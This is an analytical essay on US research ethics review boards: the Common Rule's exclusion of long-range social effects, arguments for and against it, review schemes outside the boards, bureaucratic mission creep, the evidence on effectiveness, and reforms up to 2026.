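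- "Possible long-range effects" has no time limit. A minister could announce weekly checks a month after the economist publishes, and it isn't obvious whether that is long-range.
- "Applying knowledge gained in the research" separates the use of the findings from the conduct of the study. If a volunteer in a trial of a live vaccine infects his wife, the conduct of the trial has harmed her, although she isn't a subject. If a stranger uses the published results to build a weapon, that is an application.
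- "For example" introduces the words about public policy, so policy is not the only use that boards should ignore. The exclusion also covers what a police force might do with software that guesses sexual orientation.
- "Research risks" leaves out benefits. A board may not count the homes that claimants could lose, but it may treat the knowledge as important because it could get them into work.
- "Its responsibility" refers to the board. The university can still turn the study away, and the department pointed this out when it issued the rule.

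Deleting the exclusion would have a limited effect, because the criterion it belongs to mentions only risks to subjects. The headlines about the Barrow study came from a press release, not from anyone applying the findings years later, so the exclusion arguably does not cover them. Under today's rule, a board could count the shame they might cause the people interviewed, but it would have no clear basis for counting the shame of everyone else in town. Without the exclusion, a board could ask how a new benefits policy might later hurt the economist's 400 subjects. To count the other two million claimants, it would also need a criterion that covered people outside the study.

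Many boards don't read the rule so strictly. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a document from the HHS secretary's advisory committee, reports that boards commonly consider risks to people outside a study and to their communities. It finds few explicit provisions for such people in the regulations, though researchers must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, and boards must consider risks to fetuses and newborns in some studies.

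In practice, the result depends on the board. For *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, Klitzman interviewed leaders of 34 boards and another 12 members and administrators, and found that boards differed in whether they considered social risks at all and in how they weighed them against risks to individuals. Klitzman points out that harm to a group also harms the individuals in it, which is part of the difficulty. The economist's subjects are claimants themselves, so a policy that hurts claimants may hurt them after the study ends. Under the rule's text, a board could call this either a risk to subjects or a long-range effect.

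### From a comment to a regulation

The exclusion of long-range effects began in the National Commission's report on review boards, which HEW published in November 1978. It appeared in the commentary on the requirement concerning the balance of risks and benefits; the report's list of requirements for approving a study does not mention long-range effects. The Commission's example was the effect that research might have on public policy "affecting a segment of the population".

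In a comment that the regulation left out, the Commission said that such effects could be relevant when an institution decided whether it wanted the research done there, and that the board "may advise institutional authorities in such cases". So a board worried about two million claimants could not have refused the economist's study for that reason, but it could have written to the university's president, who could have refused it.

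The 1981 regulation kept the instruction to ignore long-range effects but shortened the example to policy in general. Dropping "affecting a segment of the population" probably made little legal difference, since policy was only an example in both versions. The regulation also dropped the sentence about advice, which matters more. A board can still write to the president, but a member who reads only the regulation won't learn that the Commission thought someone might need to consider long-range effects.

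The change attracted little attention. More than a third of about 500 commenters wrote about the criteria for approval, but only a few mentioned this one. Some found it unclear and wanted it deleted, while others agreed with it. The department replied, without explaining why, that boards should look at the conduct of the research and not at its long-range effects on policy.

The Commission had also wanted boards to judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Many commenters objected that boards lacked the expertise and might stifle innovative research, and the department dropped the requirement because scientific peer review already covered it. The same objections could apply to having boards judge long-range effects. But the department could not point to anyone who was already judging those effects, and it removed the one suggestion the Commission had made about them.

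The Commission thought that effects on society mattered. In *The Belmont Report*, finished in the same month as its report on boards, it accepted that the risks of research can fall on "society at large". *Collective Risks and the Social Disvalue of Research* (2025) opens with that passage. *The Belmont Report* adds that risks and benefits to the subjects will normally carry special weight, which implies that risks and benefits to other people still carry some weight.

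One interpretation of the Commission's comment is that it had research on race and intelligence in mind and feared that boards would become political. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that genes probably explained part of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans, and that programmes to help disadvantaged children at school had failed. The dispute that followed was partly about policy. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* describes how geneticists argued over whether to publish a poll of their own views. Justin Frost, of the University of California, Berkeley, supported publishing it because people were using scientific judgments about IQ "in an attempt to influence public policy".

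The suggestion is plausible. If boards could refuse a study because of how it might affect policy on Black Americans, one board might block studies of heredity and another studies of discrimination. The phrase "a segment of the population" also fits the suggestion, but it would fit research on welfare or school busing equally well. Neither the Commission's comment nor the department's reply mentions race.

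Rothstein and colleagues say, more simply, that the exclusion is meant to stop remote risks from blocking useful research. They also suggest that it may be meant to stop benefits to society from outweighing harm to subjects. That doesn't fit the text, under which reviewers leave out risks to society but still weigh the importance of the knowledge.

### Schwartz's objection

Robert Schwartz, a law professor, objected in 1983 that the rule makes the comparison lopsided. Boards weigh benefits to subjects and to society against risks to subjects alone.

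Numbers make the problem clearer. Say that the economist's study poses a risk of 2 to its subjects, who gain nothing from it. If the government applies the findings, society will gain 10, because some people will find work sooner, and lose 9, because others will lose their income or their homes. The units are arbitrary, but they have to be the same throughout. The board's decision then depends on which effects it counts:

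| Effects on society that the board counts | Benefits | Risks and costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only, as under the Common Rule | 10 | 2 | Approve |
| Benefits and costs | 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | Refuse |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | Refuse |

On these figures, the study does more harm than good, but the board approved it because the regulation required it to.

The last row shows the problem with the easiest fix, which is to ignore both the benefits and the harms to society. A board that did this would have to refuse nearly every study that carries some risk and offers its subjects no benefit. That includes much of medical research, such as early safety trials of drugs in healthy volunteers. If boards are to treat benefits and harms alike, they have to count the harms as well.

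The consent rules have the same imbalance. Under the 1981 text, researchers must describe the benefits they expect "to the subject or to others", but only the risks to the subject. A claimant deciding whether to join the economist's study will therefore hear that it may help other unemployed people, but nobody has to tell him that it may cause them to lose their benefits.

One reply is that boards count the importance of the knowledge rather than benefits to society, and *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* denies that this amounts to requiring a public benefit. The reply has some merit, since a study of how infants learn to recognize faces may be important even if nobody ever puts it to use. But a study of weekly benefit checks is important almost entirely because someone might introduce them. It would be odd to let a board count that possibility in the study's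 favor but forbid it to consider that the checks could do harm.

The objection also has a weakness. The study in the table should go ahead only if the harm to society is below 8. If a board estimated the harm at 9, its estimate would have to be accurate to within about a tenth to justify rejecting the study, and the board would be making it years before anyone introduced the policy. Real boards can't estimate nearly that precisely. Schwartz's argument shows that the rule can lead boards to approve harmful studies, but not that boards could identify those studies.

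### The case for the exclusion

The exclusion still has defenders, including *Research and Reasons* (2025), which appeared in the same journal issue as Chapman's proposal on group risks. Several good arguments support it, and the most obvious is that committees are bad at forecasting.

To predict the harm from the economist's study, a board would have to guess what she will find, whether a government will act on it, and whether the policy will do more harm than good. If the board put these chances at one in two, one in five and one in three, the chance of a harmful policy would be their product, one in 30. But if each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true chance could be anywhere from one in 240 to about one in four, and nobody should refuse a study because of such an uncertain estimate.

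Schwartz could answer that the benefits depend on the same guesses, so a board that can't forecast the costs can't forecast the benefits either. This is right, but the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If a board wrongly approves the study, other economists can criticize it, legislators can reject the policy, and voters can remove the legislators. If a board wrongly refuses it, the evidence never exists, and nobody finds out that the board was wrong.

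That argument depends on someone being able to step in later. It works well for public policy, which is the example in the regulation, because a government has to decide to act on a finding and people can fight the decision. But the exclusion's wording also covers a method of making a virus more contagious, where the argument works badly because one malicious reader could use the method without a legislature voting first.

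Another argument is that boards would judge politics instead of risk, and there is some evidence for this. In 1985 the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin reported sending invented proposals for studies of hiring discrimination to 157 university boards. Some proposals dealt with politically sensitive kinds of discrimination, such as by race, and others with less sensitive kinds, such as by height and weight. All described the same treatment of subjects, but boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, mainly because of the political impact the findings might have.

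Under the exclusion, boards should have ignored that impact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that politics influences boards, but it doesn't show that the exclusion prevents this. The exclusion may still help a little, since a researcher who gets such a refusal can quote the regulation to the board. She couldn't do that if the regulation allowed boards to consider effects on society.

A board can also have an interest in what a study finds. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* discusses research on toxic chemicals in Massachusetts, where a committee of the state's public health department helps control access to the cancer registry. If a study found that a chemical was making people ill, the department might have to act. Such a committee could call the likely public reaction a risk and refuse the study. The article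 cites the exclusion in arguing that the committee should have only a limited role in reviewing research on people. It also cites a survey of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions, in which 36 percent had at least one tie to industry in the previous year. Nearly a third of those who reported conflicts had taken part in the reviews anyway.

This argument seems stronger than the one about forecasting. Better training might improve a board's forecasts, but it wouldn't remove a health department's reason to avoid bad news. A refusal on grounds of social harm would also be very hard to challenge, because nobody can prove that a study won't have bad effects in twenty years.

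### Whether only the United States forbids it

Rothstein and colleagues asked scholars of research ethics and law in 22 countries whether ethics committees there may consider the effects of biomedical research on society. According to the scholars, committees must consider such effects in eight countries, including Canada, China and the United Kingdom, and may consider them in another 13. Only the United States forbids it. The results were similar for effects beyond the end of the research, although only three countries required committees to consider them.

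Other countries haven't necessarily solved the problem. Of the 13 countries where committees may consider effects on society, ten allow it only because their rules don't forbid it. French committees, for example, usually don't consider these effects. Rothstein and colleagues add that in most countries nobody knows how often committees consider them, how carefully, or whether doing so has ever changed a study.

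The ratings are also matters of opinion, and the team warns that other experts might read the same rules differently. The country reports by Rothstein and colleagues contain at least one inconsistency. The scholar for Argentina answered that the country's rules permit committees to consider longer-term effects, but the summary table lists Argentina among the countries that require them to do so.

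Under the national policy of either Australia or Canada, a committee could reasonably have raised the Barrow headlines. Australia's National Statement on research ethics, which the scholars rated as permitting such review, explicitly addressed wider social risks in its 2007 edition. It gave the example of research on attitudes in a small community, which might lead to unfair discrimination and even affect property values and business investment. Canada's policy, which the scholars rated as requiring such review, treats the welfare of groups as a concern of research ethics and recognizes that research can stigmatize a group, lead to discrimination against it or damage its reputation.

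The British case is less clear. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* quotes the UK's 2020 rules for ethics committees, under which the risks to participants must be justified by the benefits expected for them "or for science and society". Like the Common Rule, that sentence counts only the benefits to society, but unlike the American rule, it doesn't forbid a committee to consider the risks to society.

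The United States is the only one of these 22 countries with such a ban, though countries outside the group may have one too. The result is still striking because the 22 include countries as different as Sweden, Qatar and Nigeria. It doesn't show that American boards should copy the others. Thirteen of the 22 country responses named ethics committees as the right bodies for this work, but the American one did not. Rothstein and colleagues point out that US board members may know little about matters such as access to health care, and that the extra work could be a substantial burden.

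### Review outside the board

Much of the research with the largest effects on society would never reach a review board even without the exclusion, because the Common Rule covers only research on human subjects. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The rule did not cover these experiments because they involved no human subjects. The US government later set up a separate review for some research on dangerous pathogens. Much of computer science also falls outside the rule, because a researcher can build and publish a program without studying people.

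Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review tries to reach such work through its funding. It began in 2020 with a grant programme for research on artificial intelligence, and it works in four steps:

1. Researchers who apply for a grant add a statement about the risks their project poses to society and what they will do to reduce them.
2. The grant programme judges the proposals on their merits and passes those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty members from different fields.
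3. The panel reads each statement and either accepts it or sends it back with questions and suggestions.
4. The university releases the money only when the researchers have completed the process.

Waeiss and colleagues, some of whom helped create the scheme, describe it as coaching. It runs separately from Stanford's review board, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it. It can also cover projects without human subjects. For example, the panel can ask a team building crime-prediction software how the police might misuse it, even if the team works only with old records.

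In 2021, Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues reported on the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants, and sent back ten of those 35. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data, and the risk that someone would use the work to cause harm. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent thought it had influenced the design of their project.

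These results are encouraging but weak. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 people, and given the team's margin of error, the true share whose designs changed could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The people who ran the scheme also ran the survey, and the respondents might want Stanford funding again. Most importantly, the survey measured only what researchers thought of the process. Testing whether the review prevents harm would require following the projects for years and comparing them with similar projects that had no review.

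Even so, the scheme avoids some of the dangers that the exclusion guards against. A panel that asks for a safeguard doesn't need to know whether the chance of misuse is one in 240 or one in four, as long as the safeguard places little burden on researchers. A panel that advises researchers also has less power to suppress an unwelcome study than a board that can refuse it. But the panel controls when funding is released, and a researcher with a politically awkward project might reasonably wonder how long it will limit itself to advice.

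NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, instead checked for ethical problems when researchers submitted papers. In 2020 it required authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms. Authors who thought the requirement didn't apply to them could say so. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organizers sent flagged papers with a good chance of acceptance to specialists in ethics. Of more than 9,000 submissions, only 13 reached the specialists. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that their authors make changes, such as removing a troubling dataset.

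The conference could therefore reject a paper rather than only ask researchers to reflect, but its review came late. By the time researchers submit a paper, they have collected the data and trained the model, and they may already have put both online. Rejecting the paper then does little to keep the work from spreading elsewhere. At Stanford, by contrast, the review happens before a team starts, so the team can still choose different data.

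Authors also have a reason to play down the harms of their own work, because a frank account can give reviewers grounds to reject the paper. The Stanford panel has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it too reads what applicants write but can ask them to reconsider. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society.

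A third approach is to put scholars of ethics, law or social science into research teams from the start. The scholars from 21 of the 22 countries in the survey by Rothstein and colleagues thought this would be useful, but those from nine countries expected biomedical researchers to object, and those from another nine couldn't say. They thought scientists would worry about losing funding or having people outside their field judge their work.

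Some questions are too large for any of these arrangements, such as whether surgeons should transplant pig organs into people. One university should not settle that question while reviewing a grant application. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, studies such questions and publishes advice that committees and governments can use. The United States has had six federal bioethics commissions or similar bodies since 1974, starting with the National Commission. The last one ended in 2017, and by 2024 the government had not appointed another.

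## Where the wider definition failed or became bureaucratic

A US review board may well spend weeks on the wording of an economist's questionnaire, even though it is not allowed to consider what a government might do with her findings. Critics call this scrutiny mission creep, the spread of review to activities and risks beyond its original purpose. Suppose a lecturer with no grant wants 200 commuters to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about bus timetables. The Common Rule does not require a board to approve it, but at many universities she would still have to apply to a review office and wait for a letter before approaching any passengers.

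One explanation for the bureaucracy is the wide scope of review. Once harm includes embarrassment, distress and loss of reputation, almost any conversation could cause it, and a board that imagines the worst has no obvious place to stop. A rival explanation is that the federal government punished several universities for breaking the rules, and the rest built compliance offices to avoid the same punishment.

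Narrowing the definition of harm should shrink the bureaucracy if the definition's scope is the problem. But it will do little if the problem is compliance, as long as universities have more to fear from a missed review than from a pointless one.

### Vague harms and federal penalties

Schrag uses history to argue against the scope of review. He finds that the officials who extended it to social science did think about it, "just not very hard". They seldom investigated what social scientists did and relied on "generalities and hypothetical cases". Hypothetical cases are a poor way to set limits on review, because anyone can imagine an interview going wrong.

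The Common Rule's structure adds to the problem. The American Association of University Professors' report *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2012) points out that governments normally list what they forbid and leave people free to do everything else. The Common Rule instead lists the research on people that doesn't need review, so anything its drafters didn't think of must be reviewed. The report also mentions boards that refused surveys because the adults answering might be dismayed or embarrassed. These "horror stories", as the report calls them, show that such refusals happen but not how often.

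C. K. Gunsalus and her colleagues popularized the term in "Mission Creep in the IRB World", a 2006 editorial in *Science*. They complained that boards regulated too much and too little at once, because reviewing interviews and public data took time from reviewing dangerous studies. They blamed unclear definitions, which fits the scope explanation. But they also blamed exaggerated precautions against federal shutdowns and lawsuits, so they partly accepted the compliance explanation.

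The sociologist Sarah Babb develops that explanation in *Regulating Human Research* (2020). She argues that for decades professors ran most boards part-time and followed the regulations only roughly. In the late 1990s, the federal office that oversaw the boards began suspending research at whole universities. In May 1999 it stopped federally funded research on people at Duke University's medical centre for several days, mainly because of problems with the board's procedures and record-keeping. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins board had approved. The next month the office suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people. Universities responded by hiring professional staff who knew the regulations in detail and could prove to an inspector that the university had followed them.

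The dates fit Babb's account better. Federal policy had covered social research since 1966, yet in March 1972 the executive director of the American Sociological Association said of the department's policy, "We haven't had much flak about it so far". The official definition of harm included social injury from 1974. Some researchers objected early, as at MIT in 1975, but Schrag himself writes that boards have become increasingly assertive towards the humanities and social sciences since the late 1990s. Between 1991 and 2001 enforcement changed a great deal, although the definition of harm barely did.

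Universities also faced penalties for too little review but not for too much. After the 1966 policy, Surgeon General Stewart promised to raise concerns with any institution that stopped research "unlikely to injure human subjects", but no university seems to have lost its funding for stopping such research. If, for example, a mistake over one harmless survey had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a suspension that cost the university $50 million, the expected loss would be $500. That would justify several hours of staff time on every survey, even if no survey ever hurt anyone.

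But fear of penalties doesn't fully explain what the new offices chose to review. A university frightened by Ellen Roche's death should have focused on drug trials, not on research involving commuters. Part of the reason is that the government also acted on a complaint about a questionnaire. Virginia Commonwealth University had mailed a survey to a man's adult daughter, asking about her relatives' health, including whether her father had been depressed. He complained, and the inquiry led to a suspension of the university's research in early 2000. Because the complaint was about privacy, a university that wanted to avoid a similar suspension had to worry about the wider kinds of harm as well.

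Canada is also hard to explain by compliance alone. In 2011 the sociologist Will van den Hoonaard described similar frustrations among Canadian social scientists, though Canada apparently had no wave of suspensions like the American one. According to the AAUP, Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical medical trials, so it could not delay sociologists' work there.

Most likely, federal penalties and the wide definition of harm both contributed. The penalties gave universities a reason to review everything that might count as risky research, and under the wide definition nearly everything might. Compliance better explains when the paperwork grew, but interviewers probably had to fill it in largely because the definition was so wide.

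### How exempt research returned to the queue

The lecturer's bus questionnaire is a good example of how this works, because the regulation seems to leave it alone twice over. It has no federal money behind it, and anonymous surveys of adults are exempt. It gets back into the queue as follows:

1. **The government writes an exemption.** The 1981 rule exempted most surveys and interviews, and the 1991 text kept the exemption for answers that nobody can trace to a person.
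2. **The university applies the federal rules to unfunded work.** To receive federal money for research on people, a university must promise that its other non-exempt research on people meets ethical standards too. It may choose its own way of checking the unfunded part. The AAUP says most universities simply send everything non-exempt to the same board, because they worry about lawsuits and about losing their federal money.
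3. **The university stops researchers from deciding that their own work is exempt.** The lecturer may be sure that her questionnaire qualifies, but she needs somebody else to confirm it.
4. **The office reviews the study to find out whether it needs review.** She describes her questions, her passengers and her plans for the data, and waits for an answer.

The third step goes back to *Exempt Research and Research That May Undergo Expedited Review*, a letter of May 5, 1995, from the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), which then enforced the rules. OPRR's director, Gary Ellis, advised that investigators "should not have the authority" to decide independently that their research is exempt. He told universities to warn investigators to check with the board or another designated authority.

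This was advice, not a new regulation. The *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which replaced OPRR in 2000, acknowledge that the regulations don't specify who may decide whether research is exempt. But a university that ignored the advice would have had to explain why if a researcher wrongly treated a study as exempt, and within a few years the office that issued it was suspending research. Other OPRR guidance says that institutions with federal approval generally required independent verification of exempt status.

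Ellis also told universities that they could review exempt studies anyway, and could use the expedited procedure to do it. He described this as an additional measure of protection, but wrote in the same letter that the exemptions were meant to streamline review. These aims conflict when a university reviews an exempt study. If a board member reads the bus questionnaire under the expedited procedure, the lecturer avoids only a committee meeting.

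OHRP gives a decent reason for the advice. Researchers have a conflict of interest when they judge whether their own studies are exempt, because they want to get started. Some will also make honest mistakes about the exemption, such as thinking that a survey is anonymous because it doesn't ask for names, even though it records email addresses.

Checking every study would address this, but it takes a lot of time. Suppose a university gets 1,000 claims of exemption a year, of which 20 are wrong, and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all takes 2,000 hours, or 100 hours for each mistake. The university could instead let researchers answer a short list of factual questions, file the answers and start their studies, and then check 100 of the claims at random. That would take 200 hours and catch only about two mistakes, but it would give the university some idea of how common and how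 serious the mistakes are. The university needs to know this to decide whether checking the rest is worth another 1,800 hours.

The AAUP would go further and exempt all surveys, interviews and public observation of competent adults, without anyone's approval. It distinguishes the risk of the research method, such as giving someone a drug, from the risk that the researcher's files leak, and sees no reason to think that board members are good at judging how to store data. That is fair, since many board members know more about chemistry or history than about encryption. But that doesn't mean nobody should check. A computer security office could inspect the researcher's laptop without a committee reading the interview questions.

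### How consistent and how costly review is

Boards disagree even about bodily risks, which suggests that vague social harms aren't the main source of confusion. In a telephone survey reported in 2004, Seema Shah and her colleagues asked 188 randomly chosen board chairs to classify the risk of research procedures on healthy children. The categories matter because a board normally can't approve a study that offers the child no benefit if the risk is more than a minor increase over minimal.

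A single blood draw was the only procedure that most IRB chairs (81 percent) considered minimal risk. For allergy skin tests, 23 percent chose minimal risk, 43 percent a minor increase over it, and 27 percent more than a minor increase. Two chairs picked at random would have agreed about the skin tests less than a third of the time. So one hospital's board could routinely approve a study of healthy children that another hospital's board would forbid.

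The chairs answered quick questions by phone, without a full study plan or colleagues to discuss it with, so real boards may disagree less. Still, skin tests are common and have a known safety record, and Shah and her colleagues found that some of the chairs' answers contradicted the available data on risk. A board that can't classify the risk of an allergy test will have a harder time classifying the risk of shame. Tapscott (2025) argues in *“Beneficence” and Its Discontents* that the social sciences can't agree even in principle on what counts as a social harm or benefit, because disputing this is part of their work. On that view, a board's decision about an interview study reflects its members' views and can't be said to raise ethical standards. This may be right about politically divisive research, but it is too strong for all of social science, since hardly anybody disputes that losing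 a job because of a leaked interview is a harm.

The best evidence about real boards comes from a study that was never meant to be about them. Lee Green and his colleagues wanted to run one observational study of medical care at 43 clinics belonging to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and they kept notes on what it took to get permission. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. According to their 2006 article, the sites decided as follows:

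| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review (which the rules didn't allow) | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full board review | 31 |
| Refused as too risky | 1 |

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, usually over the wording of the consent form, and some did so up to six times. Only 12 percent wanted any change to the procedures or substance of the study. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

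This was one study in one hospital system, soon after the federal suspensions, and the people who reported the delays had experienced them themselves. But because every board reviewed the same study, differences in the research can't explain why some treated it so differently. In most of the resubmissions, the boards were correcting documents rather than addressing vague harms, as one would expect from offices that worry about whether their files will satisfy an inspector.

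More recent complaints are similar. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue that review has entered an era of "Hyper-Protectionism". Several of their examples come from their own work. In 2006 Morris asked a board at Indiana University to let him be a subject in his own brain-imaging study of alcohol so that his students could watch. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and its approval arrived after the semester ended. Jussim says the Rutgers board regularly tells researchers doing unfunded social science to stop before they exceed their planned number of participants.

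These anecdotes come from four critics who chose them to make a point, so they don't show how a typical board behaves. In Indiana the obstacle was a consent procedure that made little sense when the researcher and the subject were the same man, and at Rutgers it was a number on a form. Neither board seems to have had a severe psychological injury in mind.

The most famous case of harmful review began with a medical success. Peter Pronovost, of Johns Hopkins, and colleagues in Michigan asked intensive care units to follow a short checklist when inserting a tube into a large vein. The checklist included washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic. In 2006 they reported that the median rate of bloodstream infections had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to zero within three months. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes, but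 these infections kill people and the checklist cost almost nothing.

Johns Hopkins had decided that the project didn't need full board review. In 2007, after a complaint, OHRP disagreed. It held that the team was doing research on human subjects because it was introducing the checklist and collecting data to learn whether the approach worked. OHRP said the project therefore needed a board's approval and either the subjects' consent or a waiver. The team stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the *New York Times* that December. In February 2008, OHRP announced that hospitals could keep using the checklist and tracking infections as long as they were only trying to improve care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

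OHRP's legal reading was defensible, because the team did want general knowledge and published what it found. But under the rule, whether hospitals could freely count infections depended on whether anyone hoped to draw general lessons from the count, even though the patients faced the same risk either way. Doctors could still wash their hands during the interruption, and nobody has shown how many infections, if any, it caused. The halt came from a broad definition of research and a regulator willing to enforce it. It is hard to blame on concern about psychological or social harm, since no one had suggested that the checklist would upset people or damage their reputations.

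Delay also matters in drug trials, but boards cause only part of it. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up clinical research, says that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can together add as much as 13 months before a trial enrols its first patient. The plan also names budget and contract negotiations as key barriers to starting a trial, so removing board review would still leave much of the delay.

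### Whether review protects participants

All this would be easier to accept if there were evidence of its benefits. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady of the NIH published a systematic review of 43 studies of US boards. The studies described how boards were organized, how long reviews took and how much boards differed. Abbott and Grady could not tell whether boards protected participants, because researchers had hardly tried to measure it.

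In June 2020 several members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the boards' quality. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, one of their questions was whether existing standards adequately protected people in clinical trials. In 2023, more than half a century after the surgeon general required review, the GAO reported that neither of the agencies in charge of it, OHRP and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had assessed whether boards were effective.

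PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics, reports that the health department's advisory committee spent a large part of its March 2023 meeting on one of the GAO's recommendations. But no later study seems to have compared outcomes for participants in reviewed research with outcomes for participants in similar research without review.

Defenders of the boards reply that prevented harms leave no record. If a board makes a researcher lower a dose, a volunteer whose liver would have been damaged never learns of the danger. Researchers may also design safer studies because they know a board will read the plan, and then even the board doesn't know what it has prevented. The case of the Brooklyn cancer injections gives this reply some support. According to a federal history quoted by the AAUP, the researchers went ahead without review by the hospital's research committee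 and over the objections of three physicians they had consulted. A committee that listened to those physicians could have stopped the work.

The reply is correct, so a low number of reported injuries can't show that review is useless. But defenders can give the same reply whatever the record is. If few people are hurt, they can say the boards prevented harm, and if many are hurt, they can say even more would have been hurt without the boards. A university could use the same argument to defend a committee that approved studies at random. Charles McCarthy's 1979 defence of survey review had this weakness too.

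Abandoned studies leave no record either, so review can have unseen drawbacks as well as unseen benefits, and neither argument shows which are larger.

Boards keep a file of the changes they ask for, so it's possible to test whether review makes studies safer. Independent experts could compare plans from before and after review, without knowing which was which, and judge which version was safer. Green and his colleagues did something like this informally, and the result reflected poorly on the boards. The test was unfair in one respect, because a low-risk study gives a board little to improve. The comparison would be more useful for drug trials, where a board might catch a dangerous dose or miss one, as happened at Johns Hopkins.

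A randomized trial could measure harm itself. A university could take studies that qualify for exemption, send half through its normal process, and let the other half start after the researcher completes a checklist. It would ask participants in both groups about distress, leaks and complaints. But the trial would have to be very large. In the National Commission's 1976 survey, about one project in 680 had a reported breach of confidentiality that was harmful or embarrassing. If review cut that rate in half, a trial would need roughly 32,000 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if projects at the same university tend to be similar.

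No single university could do this, but all the boards in the country could do it together. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) puts their number at about 2,300, so each would need to contribute about 28 projects. Drug trials would need a different design, since it would be reckless to let half of them skip review. But reviewing projects like the bus questionnaires takes a good deal of everyone's time, and a trial of those would take little effort compared with another fifty years of debate.

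### What the 2018 revision changed

The government began the revision that became the 2018 rule by asking for comments in 2011, and it got more than 1,100. The AAUP read 28 of them, mostly from scholarly associations, and found that a very common complaint was that the list of exemptions was far too short. Many of these organizations also objected to needing a board's approval for an exemption. Others complained that boards wanted to see every interview question in advance, or required signed consent forms from people before a researcher could mail them a survey. These comments are good evidence of what annoyed the associations, but they reveal little about how satisfied everyone else was, because the associations represent the fields that have complained most.

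The revised rule addressed several of the complaints. It widened the exemptions, partly by introducing limited review, and ended the requirement for yearly review of most minimal-risk studies.

But the final rule didn't undo the 1995 letter. In 2015 the government had proposed an online tool that researchers could use to learn whether a study was exempt by answering factual questions about it. A university could have relied on the result as long as the answers were accurate. The final rule left the tool out. It also left appeals optional, although every organization in the AAUP's sample that mentioned appeals wanted universities to be required to provide them.

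Some universities still make researchers wait for a decision on whether their work is exempt, even though the exemptions are wider than before. The University of Arizona (2020) requires an application from anyone who claims an exemption, and sends a formal letter when it agrees. The University of Virginia tells researchers in its health sciences programme that they cannot "self-exempt". Two universities are a small sample, and counts of low-risk applications before and after 2019 would be better evidence. But the compliance explanation predicts this behaviour. The government narrowed what needed review, and these universities kept checking everything because the revision did not reduce the penalty for getting it wrong.

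The other large reform is meant to reduce duplicate reviews. Since January 2018 the NIH has required most of its studies at several US sites to use a single board, and the Common Rule soon included a similar requirement. One board reviews the study for all the sites, and the other institutions sign agreements to rely on it. Each may still have to check state law, the local staff's training and its own conflicts of interest, so a study at twenty institutions can need nineteen sets of negotiations in addition to the single review. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023) describes persistent challenges five years after the change.

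A single board would have saved Green and his colleagues a great deal of trouble, but it might not have reached the right answer. If the site that refused their study had decided for everyone, no clinic could have taken part, and if the site that wrongly exempted it had decided, all 43 would have gone ahead without review. Using one board hides the disagreement between boards without showing which of them was right. That is reasonable for a harmless study of clinics, where delay is the main drawback of review, but more worrying for a dangerous drug, where a second opinion might save someone.

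### Federal oversight in 2026

OHRP and the FDA both inspect boards, but they inspect few of them. The GAO reports that one of the two agencies aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, that agency alone would need roughly 575 to 770 years to visit all 2,300 boards once. The GAO also found that the agencies had not examined how many inspections they need.

This is hard to explain if fear of the government keeps the compliance offices going. Part of the answer may be that inspections can also follow a complaint, as the inquiries in Virginia and Michigan did, and a university can't know which researcher will provoke a complaint. An office created in 2000 out of fear can also continue out of habit, because it now employs people whose job is to administer the rules and who have no particular reason to decide that a form is unnecessary.

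The department is now trying to speed up review. On June 22, 2026, it announced Operation TrialBlazer, largely because it fears losing early drug trials to China and Australia. The plan promises "significant IRB reform" at the FDA. The main proposal would require FDA-regulated trials at several sites, including those that companies pay for, to use a single review board. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the FDA first proposed this in September 2022, and that most of the wider plan consists of proposals, draft guidance, voluntary pilots and requests for comment. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) adds that a formal rule can take more than a year. The department also promised meetings on review board reform but gave no dates.

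One part of the initiative could give boards more to do. The department's inspector general is considering whether to protect some payments to trial participants from prosecution under anti-kickback laws. It asked the public about possible safeguards, including having review boards check the type, amount, frequency and advertising of payments. Boards already consider whether a payment might pressure someone into a risky trial, but preventing fraud against government health programmes is a different job from protecting participants, and a board that took it on would need to know some health care law. Mission creep can easily begin this way, when an official gives a committee a new check because it already reads the file.

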